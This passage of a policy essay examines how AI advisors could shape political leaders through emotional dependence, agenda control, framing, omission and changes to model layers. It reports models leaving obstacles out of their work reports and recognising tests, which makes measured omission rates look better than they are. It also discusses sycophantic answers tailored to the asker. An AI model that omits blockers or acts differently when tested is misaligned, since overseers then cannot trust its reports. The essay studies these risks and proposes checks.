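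Surveys suggest that these executives are not unusual. *CEOs Often Feel Lonely. Here's How They Can Cope* (Bourgoin, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25% of chief executives are frequently lonely and 55% moderately so. The sample was only 106 chief executives, 46 of whom gave in-depth interviews, according to The Irish Times' *Irish chief executives on how they cope with the loneliness of leadership* (2025). Fortune cites a 2012 study in which half of chief executives felt lonely, and 61% of those who did believed it hindered their performance.

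None of these figures shows that leaders are lonelier than anyone else, and there is decent evidence that power makes people less lonely. *Not so lonely at the top* (Waytz, Chou and colleagues, 2015) reports eight studies that support this. Among 309 people online, those who felt more powerful were much less lonely (a correlation of −0.57). The researchers also told 202 people that they would be either the boss or the subordinate in a ten-minute task with a stranger, and the bosses reported less loneliness. But such a brief role is very different from running a country, so this result may not apply to national leaders.

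*All the Lonely People* (McCarthy, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 213 articles on loneliness and work and found mixed evidence on whether leaders are lonelier. Many studies describe leadership as lonely, and teachers became lonelier after promotion because their ties with former peers weakened. But two studies found no significant difference in loneliness between managers and other staff.

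So leaders may well be no lonelier than other people, but the risk doesn't depend on that comparison. If even a quarter of leaders are often lonely, many have a reason to confide in an advisor that answers at any hour.

A leader may also find an AI advisor's sympathy easier to believe than a subordinate's. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which power made people more cynical about others' generosity, because they suspected subordinates of having ulterior motives. A minister who doubts her deputy's sympathy might accept an AI advisor's as sincere.

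Fear of leaks can also lead leaders to confide in an AI. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 17 of 24 people who used AI for emotional support said they chose it partly because it felt safer from judgement and from unwanted sharing of what they disclosed. For a head of government, this feeling is partly mistaken. Confiding in an AI avoids the risk that a human confidant will gossip, but a conversation stored on a server can be stolen, subpoenaed or read by an administrator.

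However, a prime minister has a private office, a party and a press corps, and somebody would notice if she kept her security chiefs waiting. She can also turn to people with competing views instead of the advisor. These protections are plausible but untested. Tomé's experience suggests that a person can be surrounded by others at work and still have no one to talk to.

The surveys all cover executives. Most of what is known about political leaders' confidants comes from biographies and scandals, and the scandals show that human confidants are risky too. South Korea's president Park Geun-hye, for example, lost office in 2017 after she let Choi Soon-sil, a friend with no government post, see official documents and influence state business.

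### What trials with ordinary users found

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

Average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose their own hours, so dependence could have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

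At average levels of use, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. But among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply with non-personal topics, such as how history shaped technology. Keeping conversations to business may therefore protect leaders less than they might expect.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) argues that emotional support usually grows out of ordinary tasks. For example, a minister might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is for, and get a sympathetic reply. Using the same trial, the paper reports that after 28 days of personal conversations, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for discussing them with an AI had risen by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed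 non-personal topics. Heavy work-related use might therefore make a leader miss the advisor without making her prefer it to her friends, though both findings come from questionnaires.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also studied real use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which applied automated classifiers to more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. Most use was neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to any particular prime minister, who could be in either group.

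*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest causal evidence. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity as it wrote to change how much it acted like a friend, a more precise method than instructing it in words. A relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding version was cool and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

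| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood and connected (0–100) | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Helpfulness (0–100) | No significant difference |
| Emotional and social health | No significant difference |

Participants' attachment to the AI outlasted its novelty. People at first found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session that lead had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of other dependencies. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

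Six points out of a hundred is a modest effect, and four weeks is a short time. But a moderate dose produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that dose. A leader can therefore be exposed without using a companion app.

Longer-term evidence is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The study can't show which came first, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

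Not every trial points towards dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

### Attachment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service for its Claude models. A language model rated each conversation, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. These rates are shares of conversations, so they do not measure how many people were attached.

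The study mainly examined disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate or their judgements and actions depart from their own values. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had happened were more common where attachment was stronger. Of the four factors studied, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the largest associations with disempowerment. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it.

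When users did treat Claude as an authority, they most often treated it as an expert, mentor or advisor, which is the role a leader's AI advisor has by design. But the risk was higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 3% on law and government and about 1% on business and finance.

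### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and some users grieved. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. OpenAI later announced that developers would lose access to the model in February 2026, and users continued to protest under the slogan "Keep4o".

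Many of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o specifically. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who thought of it as a person with a soul. One insisted that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. Giving a successor the old advisor's notes would not have satisfied this user.

The protesters also organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% were about collective action to keep it, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance.

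Attachment does not explain all of these reactions. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning, but also an English-speaking user who thought the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself. Wanting to keep a tool that works better is sensible. The posts come from people who cared enough to write them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of GPT-4o's users felt bereaved.

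### How dependence could affect decisions

The imaginary prime minister rejects most of her advisor's recommendations, so dependence would have to affect her decisions in some other way. Four ways are likely, though none has been documented in a leader.

A decision-maker who depends emotionally on an AI advisor may become reluctant to question it. If its disapproval hurts, she may avoid asking about a plan she suspects is weak, and she may defend the advisor when officials find errors in its work. The evidence from ordinary users is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found a link between attachment and acting on distorted advice, but they did not test whether attached users asked fewer hard questions.

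A prime minister who is emotionally attached to her AI advisor may resist replacing it, as ordinary users did when they campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Those users could only post and cancel subscriptions, but a prime minister could overrule her security staff and keep an outdated model running. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety problem.

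A leader who depends emotionally on an AI advisor may tell it things that give others leverage over her. Such disclosure is well documented in ordinary users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model, and friendlier models and emotional topics raised it further. The risk that others would gain leverage is so far only an argument, but it is plausible. A transcript in which a prime minister says she no longer trusts her defence minister would be very useful to a rival party or a foreign intelligence service.

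Finally, she may withdraw from human colleagues. In studies of ordinary users, Zhang and colleagues found less in-person contact among heavily engaged users, and some of the most dependent users in Sharma and colleagues' data dismissed therapy or family as useless. But the associations were small, and Kirk and colleagues found no effect on social health after four weeks. Even a small withdrawal could matter in a cabinet, because if she stops phoning her chancellor late at night, the chancellor loses a chance to warn her about problems with the budget.

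### The case for a steady confidant

A confidant could also improve a leader's judgement. A prime minister who has talked through her fear at night may be calmer the next morning and less likely to take it out on her staff. She may tell an AI that she doesn't understand a briefing when she wouldn't admit it to the officials who wrote it. If the executives who think loneliness hinders their performance are right, relieving it should help them do their jobs.

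Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt a little better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but the boost shrank over the weeks and brought no lasting improvement in well-being. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but also showed more problematic use of their companion chatbots.

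Nobody seems to have tested whether feeling better also leads to deciding better. It probably depends on whether the leader can still bear to hear the advisor disagree, and whether she also talks to people. A confidant that helps her prepare for a cabinet meeting is doing what a good friend does, but it is doing harm if she cancels the meeting because she has already talked the matter over with it, even if its advice was wise.

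Kirk and colleagues' trial also gives a reason to keep the conversation on policy. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British political debates. After a month, the politics group had slightly better emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated their AI as more helpful. They also relied on it less, both in wanting to take problems to it and in acting on its advice. Fang and colleagues, however, found that among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply for those discussing non-personal topics. The trials used different models, measures and topics, so it is hard to say which result a leader should expect.

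### Remedies and whether they work

Making the advisor less like a friend is the measure with the best evidence. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants found the relationship-avoiding models just as helpful, grew to find them more engaging over the month, and felt less sad when conversations ended. An operator could ask for a professional tone in the system prompt, but this is cruder than the method Kirk and colleagues used. In a trial, Fang and colleagues used system prompts to create an emotionally engaging voice and a neutral one, and the engaging voice did not make people more dependent. An advisor can also be too cold. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding model at the end of the Kirk study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

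Limiting memory looks less promising. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers from emotionally supportive conversations, arguing that memory builds familiarity. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave only some models access to earlier conversations, it mostly made no difference. Participants noticed the memory and saw the AI as slightly more of a friend, by about 3 points out of 100. For now, a leader's office has better reasons to limit memory than preventing emotional dependence.

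Shi and colleagues also propose a notice when a conversation turns from work to emotional support, and regular prompts to take the same worry to a friend or a professional. They have not tested either idea. A prompt would be easy to add, but it would irritate a prime minister who can't discuss a hostage crisis with her friends. She would need a named person with the right security clearance to talk to. Bourgoin and colleagues likewise list outside networks among the ways chief executives can cope with loneliness.

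An office that schedules breaks from the AI advisor to let reliance fade can also use them to look for emotional dependence. The breaks should fall in quiet periods, with a human confidant available. If the prime minister asks every evening when the advisor will be back, that may be a sign of emotional dependence that her staff could not have found by counting her decisions. A finance minister who complains that his briefings are too long is only missing a convenience. Nobody has tested whether such breaks reduce emotional dependence, and a short one might only make the prime minister more eager to return to the advisor.

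An office can also prepare for the provider to retire the model. It could introduce the successor while the old model is still running, and have someone who doesn't confide in either model choose between them.

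## How an advisor shapes which questions and options a leader sees

Agenda-setting power is influence over which questions, facts and options reach a decision-maker, and in what order and framing. A prime minister who rejects 95 of every 100 recommendations from her AI advisor may still let it decide which issues she considers each day. Counting the recommendations she follows won't reveal this influence, because the advisor exerts it before she has a recommendation to accept or reject.

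Suppose an AI advisor writes her morning briefing. Overnight, 210 reports, letters and news items have come in, and the page has room for ten. One of the 210 is an inspector's report on a cracked dam above a town. The advisor can affect what she does about the dam in six ways:

| Means | What it could do to the dam report |
|---|---|
| Selecting | A row over a minister's holiday takes the tenth place on the page, and the dam gets none. |
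| Omitting | The briefing gives the cost of repairs, 40 million, but not the 3 million it would cost to lower the reservoir. |
| Ordering | The dam comes ninth, and she rarely reads past the sixth item. |
| Framing | The dam has "a 98% chance of holding this winter", not "a one in fifty chance of failing". |
| Timing | The item appears the day after she signs off the budget. |
| Summarising | Forty pages become "Inspector recommends monitoring", without the condition that monitoring is enough only until the snow melts. |

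Good briefings use the same six means as bad ones, since nobody can read 210 items before breakfast.

A leader can resist persuasion more easily than she can notice an omission. If her AI advisor's briefing argues for building a dam before a new road, she can see the argument and answer it, but she can't ask about an option she has never heard of. A fact-checker could catch a lie, such as a claim that the inspector found no cracks, but a briefing that leaves out an option can still pass a fact-check. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a May 2026 report on chatbot use by ministers and officials, calls such answers "accurate-but-skewed". It found that government guidance mostly warns officials about false information and discrimination, which are different problems.

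The boundaries between framing, persuasion, omission and falsehood are blurry. Framing is partly persuasion, and an omission can lead to a falsehood. For example, if the advisor leaves out an option cheaper than repairs, and the leader asks whether there is one, it would be false to answer no.

An advisor has less of this power in an ordinary chat, where the leader chooses the question. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, is somewhere in between. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, Claude in particular, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch, he gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. He picks the subject, but the model supplies the headings and some of the options. The repeated rounds give him several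 chances to disagree with it. He also seems closer than Ulf Kristersson to having one main AI advisor, though it is not known whether he has its memory switched on.

### One option on the page

The standard model of agenda-setting power comes from local referendums. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers officials, such as school superintendents, who put a single spending proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. Voters who want an amount between the two can't choose it, because nobody else may make a proposal.

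Now put a leader in the voters' place and a human chief of staff in the superintendent's. The leader thinks the country should spend 5 billion a year on flood defences, and it currently spends 2 billion. The chief of staff would like 10 billion, and he offers her one figure to accept or refuse. If she judges every figure by its distance from 5, she accepts an offer $y$ whenever it is no further away than the status quo $q$:

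$$|y-5|\le|q-5|$$

With $q=2$ she accepts anything from 2 to 8, so he offers 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that ties go to the proposal; otherwise he would offer slightly less.) She ends up 3 billion above her ideal instead of 3 billion below it, which she considers no better.

| Current spending (billions) | Figures she would accept | What he offers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Only 5 | Nothing new |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
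| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 |

An advisor's power grows as the status quo gets worse, so it is greatest in emergencies. A finance minister facing a bank run on a Sunday night will accept almost any plan rather than have none when the markets open, and she is also more likely than usual to ask for a single recommendation.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that zero-base budgeting, which reformers hoped would cut waste, could lead to larger budgets. Under this system, an agency must justify its whole budget afresh instead of starting from last year's. If the alternative to the agency's proposal is no budget at all, legislators who want to keep the agency running may have to accept a bigger figure than before.

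The model makes strong assumptions. One proposer makes one offer, and the voters decide once. The proposer knows exactly what they will accept, everyone knows what each outcome would bring, and the proposer can't change the fallback. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that these assumptions put "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

Unlike a voter in a polling booth, a leader who is offered one option can type "give me two more options". The chief of staff's power therefore depends on the leader not asking. The transport minister in the earlier example had made herself less likely to ask, because her advisor's memory held the note "Prefers one recommendation to a list".

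The assumption about the fallback also fails, to her disadvantage, because whoever writes the briefing describes what will happen if she does nothing. Suppose the existing defences are really worth 4 on her scale, but the briefing makes them sound like 2. She then accepts 8 and ends up 3 away from her ideal of 5, when doing nothing would have left her 1 away. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, someone who accepts an offer never ends up worse off than under the status quo. A leader's office should probably get its account of the status quo from someone other than the advisor proposing to change it.

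A long-serving advisor also makes many proposals, one after another. This gives it no extra influence over a single leader who knows the facts and whose aims stay the same, because she has to agree to every step. A cabinet is more exposed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if voters' preferences meet a certain condition, a proposer who can keep making new proposals to the group gets exactly what she wants, whatever the starting point. Problems of dividing money satisfy that condition.

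A simplified version has three short-sighted ministers sharing 90 million, and a proposer who wants the money for a pet project:

| Proposal | Minister A | Minister B | Minister C | Pet project | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | A and B |
| Second | 0 | 32 | 1 | 57 | B and C |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 | 87 | A and C |

Each proposal makes two of the three ministers slightly better off, yet after three votes they have 3 million left between them. Ali and colleagues show that looking ahead doesn't protect voters from this. Real cabinets are better protected, since they rarely decide by majority vote and ministers make deals with one another. But a cabinet that takes its proposals from one source for years should sometimes compare the latest proposal with its starting position.

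### An honest inquiry with a slant

An advisor can also steer a leader by choosing what to investigate, even if it reports every result truthfully. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full outcome to a judge.

The same numbers work for a leader deciding on projects. Each project has a 30% chance of being sound, and she approves it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. With no inquiry she approves nothing. With a perfect inquiry she approves 30 projects in every 100. An official who wants as many approvals as possible can do better by designing an inquiry that clears every sound project and three in seven of the unsound ones. Out of 100 projects, it clears all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. When she hears that a project has passed,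 she works out that

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{cleared})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=0.5$$

and approves it. She approves 60 projects, twice as many as are sound, even though she knows how the official designed the inquiry and why.

The inquiry also hasn't made her right more often. If she rejected all 100 projects without looking, she would be right about 70 of them. With the inquiry, she is right about the 30 sound projects she approves and the 40 unsound ones she rejects, which is also 70.

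In a briefing, the "inquiry" might mean choosing which experts to consult, which years of data to use or which countries to compare. An official who wants a new railway could compare it with railways in five countries, chosen because most such lines look successful there, and still report every figure correctly.

The official's gains are limited because her beliefs have to average out to 30%. The largest share of projects he can get approved is the prior chance divided by her threshold, here $0.3/0.5=60\%$. She can defend herself by committing to approve only projects that are at least 90% likely to be sound. He can then win approval for at most a third of all projects. To get that many, he has to design a much better inquiry, and she will be right about 97 projects in 100. Sticking to the rule is hard when a project looks 70% likely to be sound and everyone in the room wants it.

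Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the leader and the official start from the same estimate, that the leader reasons perfectly and knows how the official designed the inquiry, and that the official can't hide or alter the result. Leaders will often reason imperfectly and not know how the inquiry was designed, and it is especially hard to know how an AI advisor searched for evidence.

### An advisor without aims

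Both models depend on someone having a goal, but an AI advisor may have no goal about flood defences. The consequences of this differ between the two models.

When an advisor makes a single offer, its lack of a goal mostly protects the leader. An advisor trained purely to win her approval would suggest 5 billion, her favorite figure. It might do so even if 5 billion is a bad idea, but that is the separate problem of flattery. An advisor with a fixed lean towards big spending would suggest 10 billion every time, and she would refuse, leaving spending at its current 2 billion. The chief of staff got 8 billion because he knew how far she would go and stopped there. An AI advisor could gain the same knowledge from years of notes on what she accepted and refused, but its training or instructions would also have to direct it to use those notes to push for more spending. A provider or operator could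 do that deliberately.

An advisor's inquiry can mislead a leader without anyone intending it. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed projects are sound, and the advisor's search software finds favourable documents more easily than critical ones. The advisor therefore clears all 30 sound projects and 50 of the 70 unsound ones. A leader who knew about this slant would reject all 80, because most are unsound, but one who assumes the search was thorough approves them all and makes 50 mistakes.

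A leader may find it hard to tell how her AI advisor has shaped the options she sees. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that interprets the situation, out of the user's sight, and then recommends options. Even if its recommendations are consistent with one another, an observer can't in general tell whether the AI ranks the options oddly or has misread the context. The AI in the paper's model may also consider options that aren't available. An official who checks the advisor has limits too. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested commercial models on Romanian legislation, proposes the term "cascading bounded rationality" for failures that compound because the politician, the model and the evaluator all have limited capacities.

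Some evidence suggests that AI models have slants nobody seems to have planned. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when users asked what to invest in, what to study or which jobs to pursue, models repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. That might sometimes be good advice, given how fast the industry has grown. But the same slant could put an AI scheduling system at the top of the list when a health minister asks how to shorten hospital queues, and the suggestion would look sensible.

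### Evidence on framing

An early experiment, from 2024, tested whether consulting ChatGPT changes the kind of solution people propose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes how MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery division. Drivers had been switching off an app that tracked their speeding, hard braking and phone use, because they found it invasive and sometimes unfair. Each student proposed three solutions, either after consulting ChatGPT or from their own reflection and experience. Those who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers or adding cameras. The others more often proposed listening to the drivers or reviewing their workloads.

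The students who used ChatGPT leaned towards control even when it had also suggested more humane options. The researchers conclude that using the tool may itself prime people to look for technical, controlling answers. If they are right, giving a leader a better list of options won't fully solve the problem. But the experiment didn't include students who consulted a human colleague or a search engine instead, so the effect might not be specific to AI. The participants were also students working on an invented problem, and the 2024 models are now several generations old.

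AlgorithmWatch ran small tests of newer framing effects, using requests like those an official might write. In one, a model drafted replies to the offices of two German politicians, each of which had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, had said it favoured strong regulation, and the model replied that the evidence better supported that. The office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, had said it worried about the burden on companies, and the model replied that the evidence better supported caution. It gave both answers with "Medium confidence".

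The emails differed in both name and stated opinion, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. Similar changes in other tests made no difference, and sometimes the model wrote that the request was pushing it towards a conclusion. A model's verdict on the evidence can therefore change when the asker's name and stated opinion change together, but the test doesn't show how often.

In another test, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the request attributed it to a university's economic institute, and at 0.58 when the request attributed the same words to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated the foundation's support as implausible. Many people would instead think that an argument must be good if it has convinced an opponent. An advisor with this bias could place the most informative items lower on the page. For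 example, if the dam's operator says that the dam is unsafe, even though it would have to pay for the repairs, the prime minister needs to see that warning first.

AlgorithmWatch also discusses a possible case at the highest level of government. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and noticed that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls the example extreme and unprovable, and officials could easily have come up with such a simple formula themselves. If a chatbot did supply it, the wording of the question had already shaped much of the answer by treating trade deficits as something to solve.

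Two experiments suggest that skewed or one-sided framing often has less effect than one might fear. Maier and colleagues found that AI advisors shared more facts than human ones and more often gave an opinion and reasons for it, yet people's donations stayed the same. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot's framing favoured the user's first inclination in all 30 tasks, but people who leaned in opposite directions still moved closer together. These results are more reassuring about framing than about omission, because the researchers had told participants what they were deciding, so nobody could lose an option because the AI failed to mention it.

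### Evidence on omission

The most recent evidence on omission concerns AI agents' reports on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two of the tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

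These tests did not involve advice to leaders, but the same failure would be serious in a briefing. If the advisor can't open the dam report, it might write the page from the other 209 items without mentioning the missing report. The page would then look complete to the prime minister. Her office could give the advisor a standing instruction to list every document it couldn't open, and the Codex result suggests this would help.

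An AI advisor could leave out obstacles more often in ordinary use than in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it detects a test, the measured rate of omission will be too low. An office can partly check for this by occasionally hiding a file and seeing whether the advisor reports that it is missing.

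### Coordination friction and cognitive friction

Leaders learn some things from people who did not intend to brief them. For example, an official who phones a dam inspector to check a date may learn that the inspector is afraid the dam is unsafe, and pass that on to the leader. If an AI agent finds the date in a database instead, nobody makes the call and the leader misses the warning.

In their commentary on Mark Zuckerberg's "CEO agent", Ottino and Uzzi distinguish two kinds of friction in an organisation. Coordination friction is the effort spent on scheduling, paperwork, approvals and reconciling data that don't match. Cognitive friction arises when people look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. They think AI can usefully remove much of the coordination friction, but they worry that the staff who slow an answer down are also the people who challenge the question, point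 out an anomaly or remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago.

One proposal is that AI should be a "sensemaker", which exposes contradictions and builds the strongest case against the user's position, instead of a "peacemaker", which smooths disagreements into one coherent answer. A peacemaking briefing might read "Experts are monitoring the crack". A sensemaking one might read "The inspector thinks the dam could fail in spring. The owner's engineer disagrees, and they are using different measurements." The longer version leaves less room for other items, so a briefing can't treat every subject this way.

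Ottino and Uzzi offer an argument but no measurements. The closest evidence is from Giesswein, where clumsy pauses for ChatGPT, a form of coordination friction, seem to have helped the executives think. Good friction may therefore be harder to separate from bad than the two names suggest.

Staff also filter, often for worse reasons than an AI would have. Ottino and Uzzi accept that the higher people rise, the more others filter what they hear. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the company that made its booster rockets first recommended in writing against launching in such cold weather. Its managers then reversed the recommendation, and the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original one. An AI advisor with access to everyone's files could have shown them that document first, without the risk of angering a boss.

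This reply is strong when the bad news exists in writing and the advisor can read it, but many offices will not give an AI advisor that much access. If it receives only the papers that senior officials have approved, it summarises what they have already filtered and leaves out still more. Some officials may also stop putting awkward things in memos once they know that the prime minister's advisor reads every one.

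People who filter information for a leader also differ in what they omit. If a treasury official and an environment official each write a note on the dam, a fact that one drops may appear in the other's. A single AI advisor is more likely to leave out the same kind of thing every morning, which is one reason to consult competing advisors.

### Finding out what is missing

A leader can't detect an omission by reading the advisor's summary more carefully. Asking the advisor what it left out is worth doing, but the answer comes from the same system and may have the same gaps. AlgorithmWatch supports phrasing the same request to a chatbot in several ways, which can show how much the answer depends on the wording.

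An office can also check the rejected items directly. Suppose the advisor leaves 200 items off the morning page, and an official reads ten of them, picked at random. If five of the 200 deserved a place, the official has about a 23% chance of finding at least one that morning, and about a 93% chance over ten working days with similar omissions. The official has to judge the items without the advisor's help, and preferably before seeing the advisor's page. Several weeks without a serious find would also be good evidence that the advisor's selection is sound.

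This only works for items that reached the advisor. If the inspector never wrote the report, or a deputy didn't pass it on, it is not among the 210, and the prime minister will hear about the dam only if somebody calls her.

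## Who controls the advisor's updates, instructions and loyalties

An official who checks an AI advisor's briefings every morning learns only how the advisor behaved on those mornings. Between checks, the provider can replace the model, the operator can rewrite its instructions, and a single outside document can add a false note to its memory. None of these changes would alter the name or screen the prime minister sees.

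### The layers that can change the advice

The weights, system prompt, memory and connected documents all affect an answer. Many commercial systems also have filters, separate programs that screen questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A filter can block an answer or cut part of it.

| Layer | Who can change it | Whether the leader would notice |
|---|---|---|
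| Weights | The provider, a government that can put pressure on the provider, or an intruder who tampers with the training | Perhaps a new tone. Probably not a slant on a few subjects. |
| System prompt | The operator, the provider if it adds instructions of its own, or an employee of either acting alone | Only if the change is clumsy |
| Filters | The provider or the operator, sometimes because a government requires it | A refusal is obvious, but a missing paragraph isn't |
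| Memory | The leader, her staff, the software itself, or an intruder | Yes, if the software displays the notes and somebody reads them |
| Connected data | Officials, and anyone whose documents or web pages the advisor reads | Rarely, unless she knows the documents herself |

The minister's staff have the most control over the parts of the advisor that affect only her. They can read and correct her notes, but they couldn't learn much from the model's weights even if they had a copy.

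Small changes to a system prompt can greatly affect the advice a minister gets. Suppose a deputy who wants the rail upgrade adds the line "Treat announced projects as settled" to the system prompt of the transport minister's advisor. The advisor stops listing a delay to the upgrade as an option, and the minister may conclude that there is no longer a good case for delay. A filter can do similar damage by accident. If it cuts a paragraph about evacuating the town below the dam because the paragraph mentions mass deaths, the prime minister gets a shorter page with no sign that anything is missing.

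A government's power over the provider matters most to leaders of other countries. A Portuguese prime minister who uses an American model depends on a company that the US government can pressure, and switching to a Chinese model would give the Chinese government the same opportunity.

Companies that host a model for others can also add restrictions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that customers have little insight into any of these changes. It proposes measuring them from outside by asking several models the same questions and looking for subjects on which one provider's model behaves differently from the rest. This can show that a model is unusual, but not which model is right, since there is no agreed standard for a neutral answer.

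### The same voice with different weights

Suppose a prime minister has consulted one AI advisor for four years. On Sunday night the provider replaces its weights with those of a newer model. On Monday the advisor has the same name and voice, and it still has its notes about her, so it asks how the dam inspection went. Should she trust it as much as she did on Friday?

There is a decent case that she should transfer her trust to the newer model. The notes still contain the reasons for her past decisions, and the provider still has most of the same staff, training methods and tests. People often transfer trust this way, as passengers who trust an airline do with each new pilot. The newer model may also be better. And she may have been trusting a changing system all along. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT, all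 under the same name.

The case against is that her trust rests on a record of good advice, and the old weights produced much of that record. If her private secretary resigned and a stranger with the same voice and the old secretary's diaries took over, she would want to know before saying anything confidential, because the diaries would make the stranger seem familiar without making him trustworthy. The five updates to GPT-4o can also support this case, because each one made the earlier record a slightly worse guide.

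Suppose, using invented numbers, that she was able to check 200 of the old advisor's recommendations and 190 were right. An advisor that is right only 70% of the time would almost never do that well, so on Friday she could rule out having one that bad. Suppose also that nine updates in ten produce an advisor that is right 95% of the time, and one in ten produces an advisor that is right 70% of the time. On Monday she has a 10% chance of having the worse one. Her expected share of right answers has fallen only from 95% to 92.5%, but she can no longer rule out a serious fault.

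She can win back most of this confidence quickly. If the new model gets 19 of the next 20 checkable questions right, the odds that she has the good advisor are

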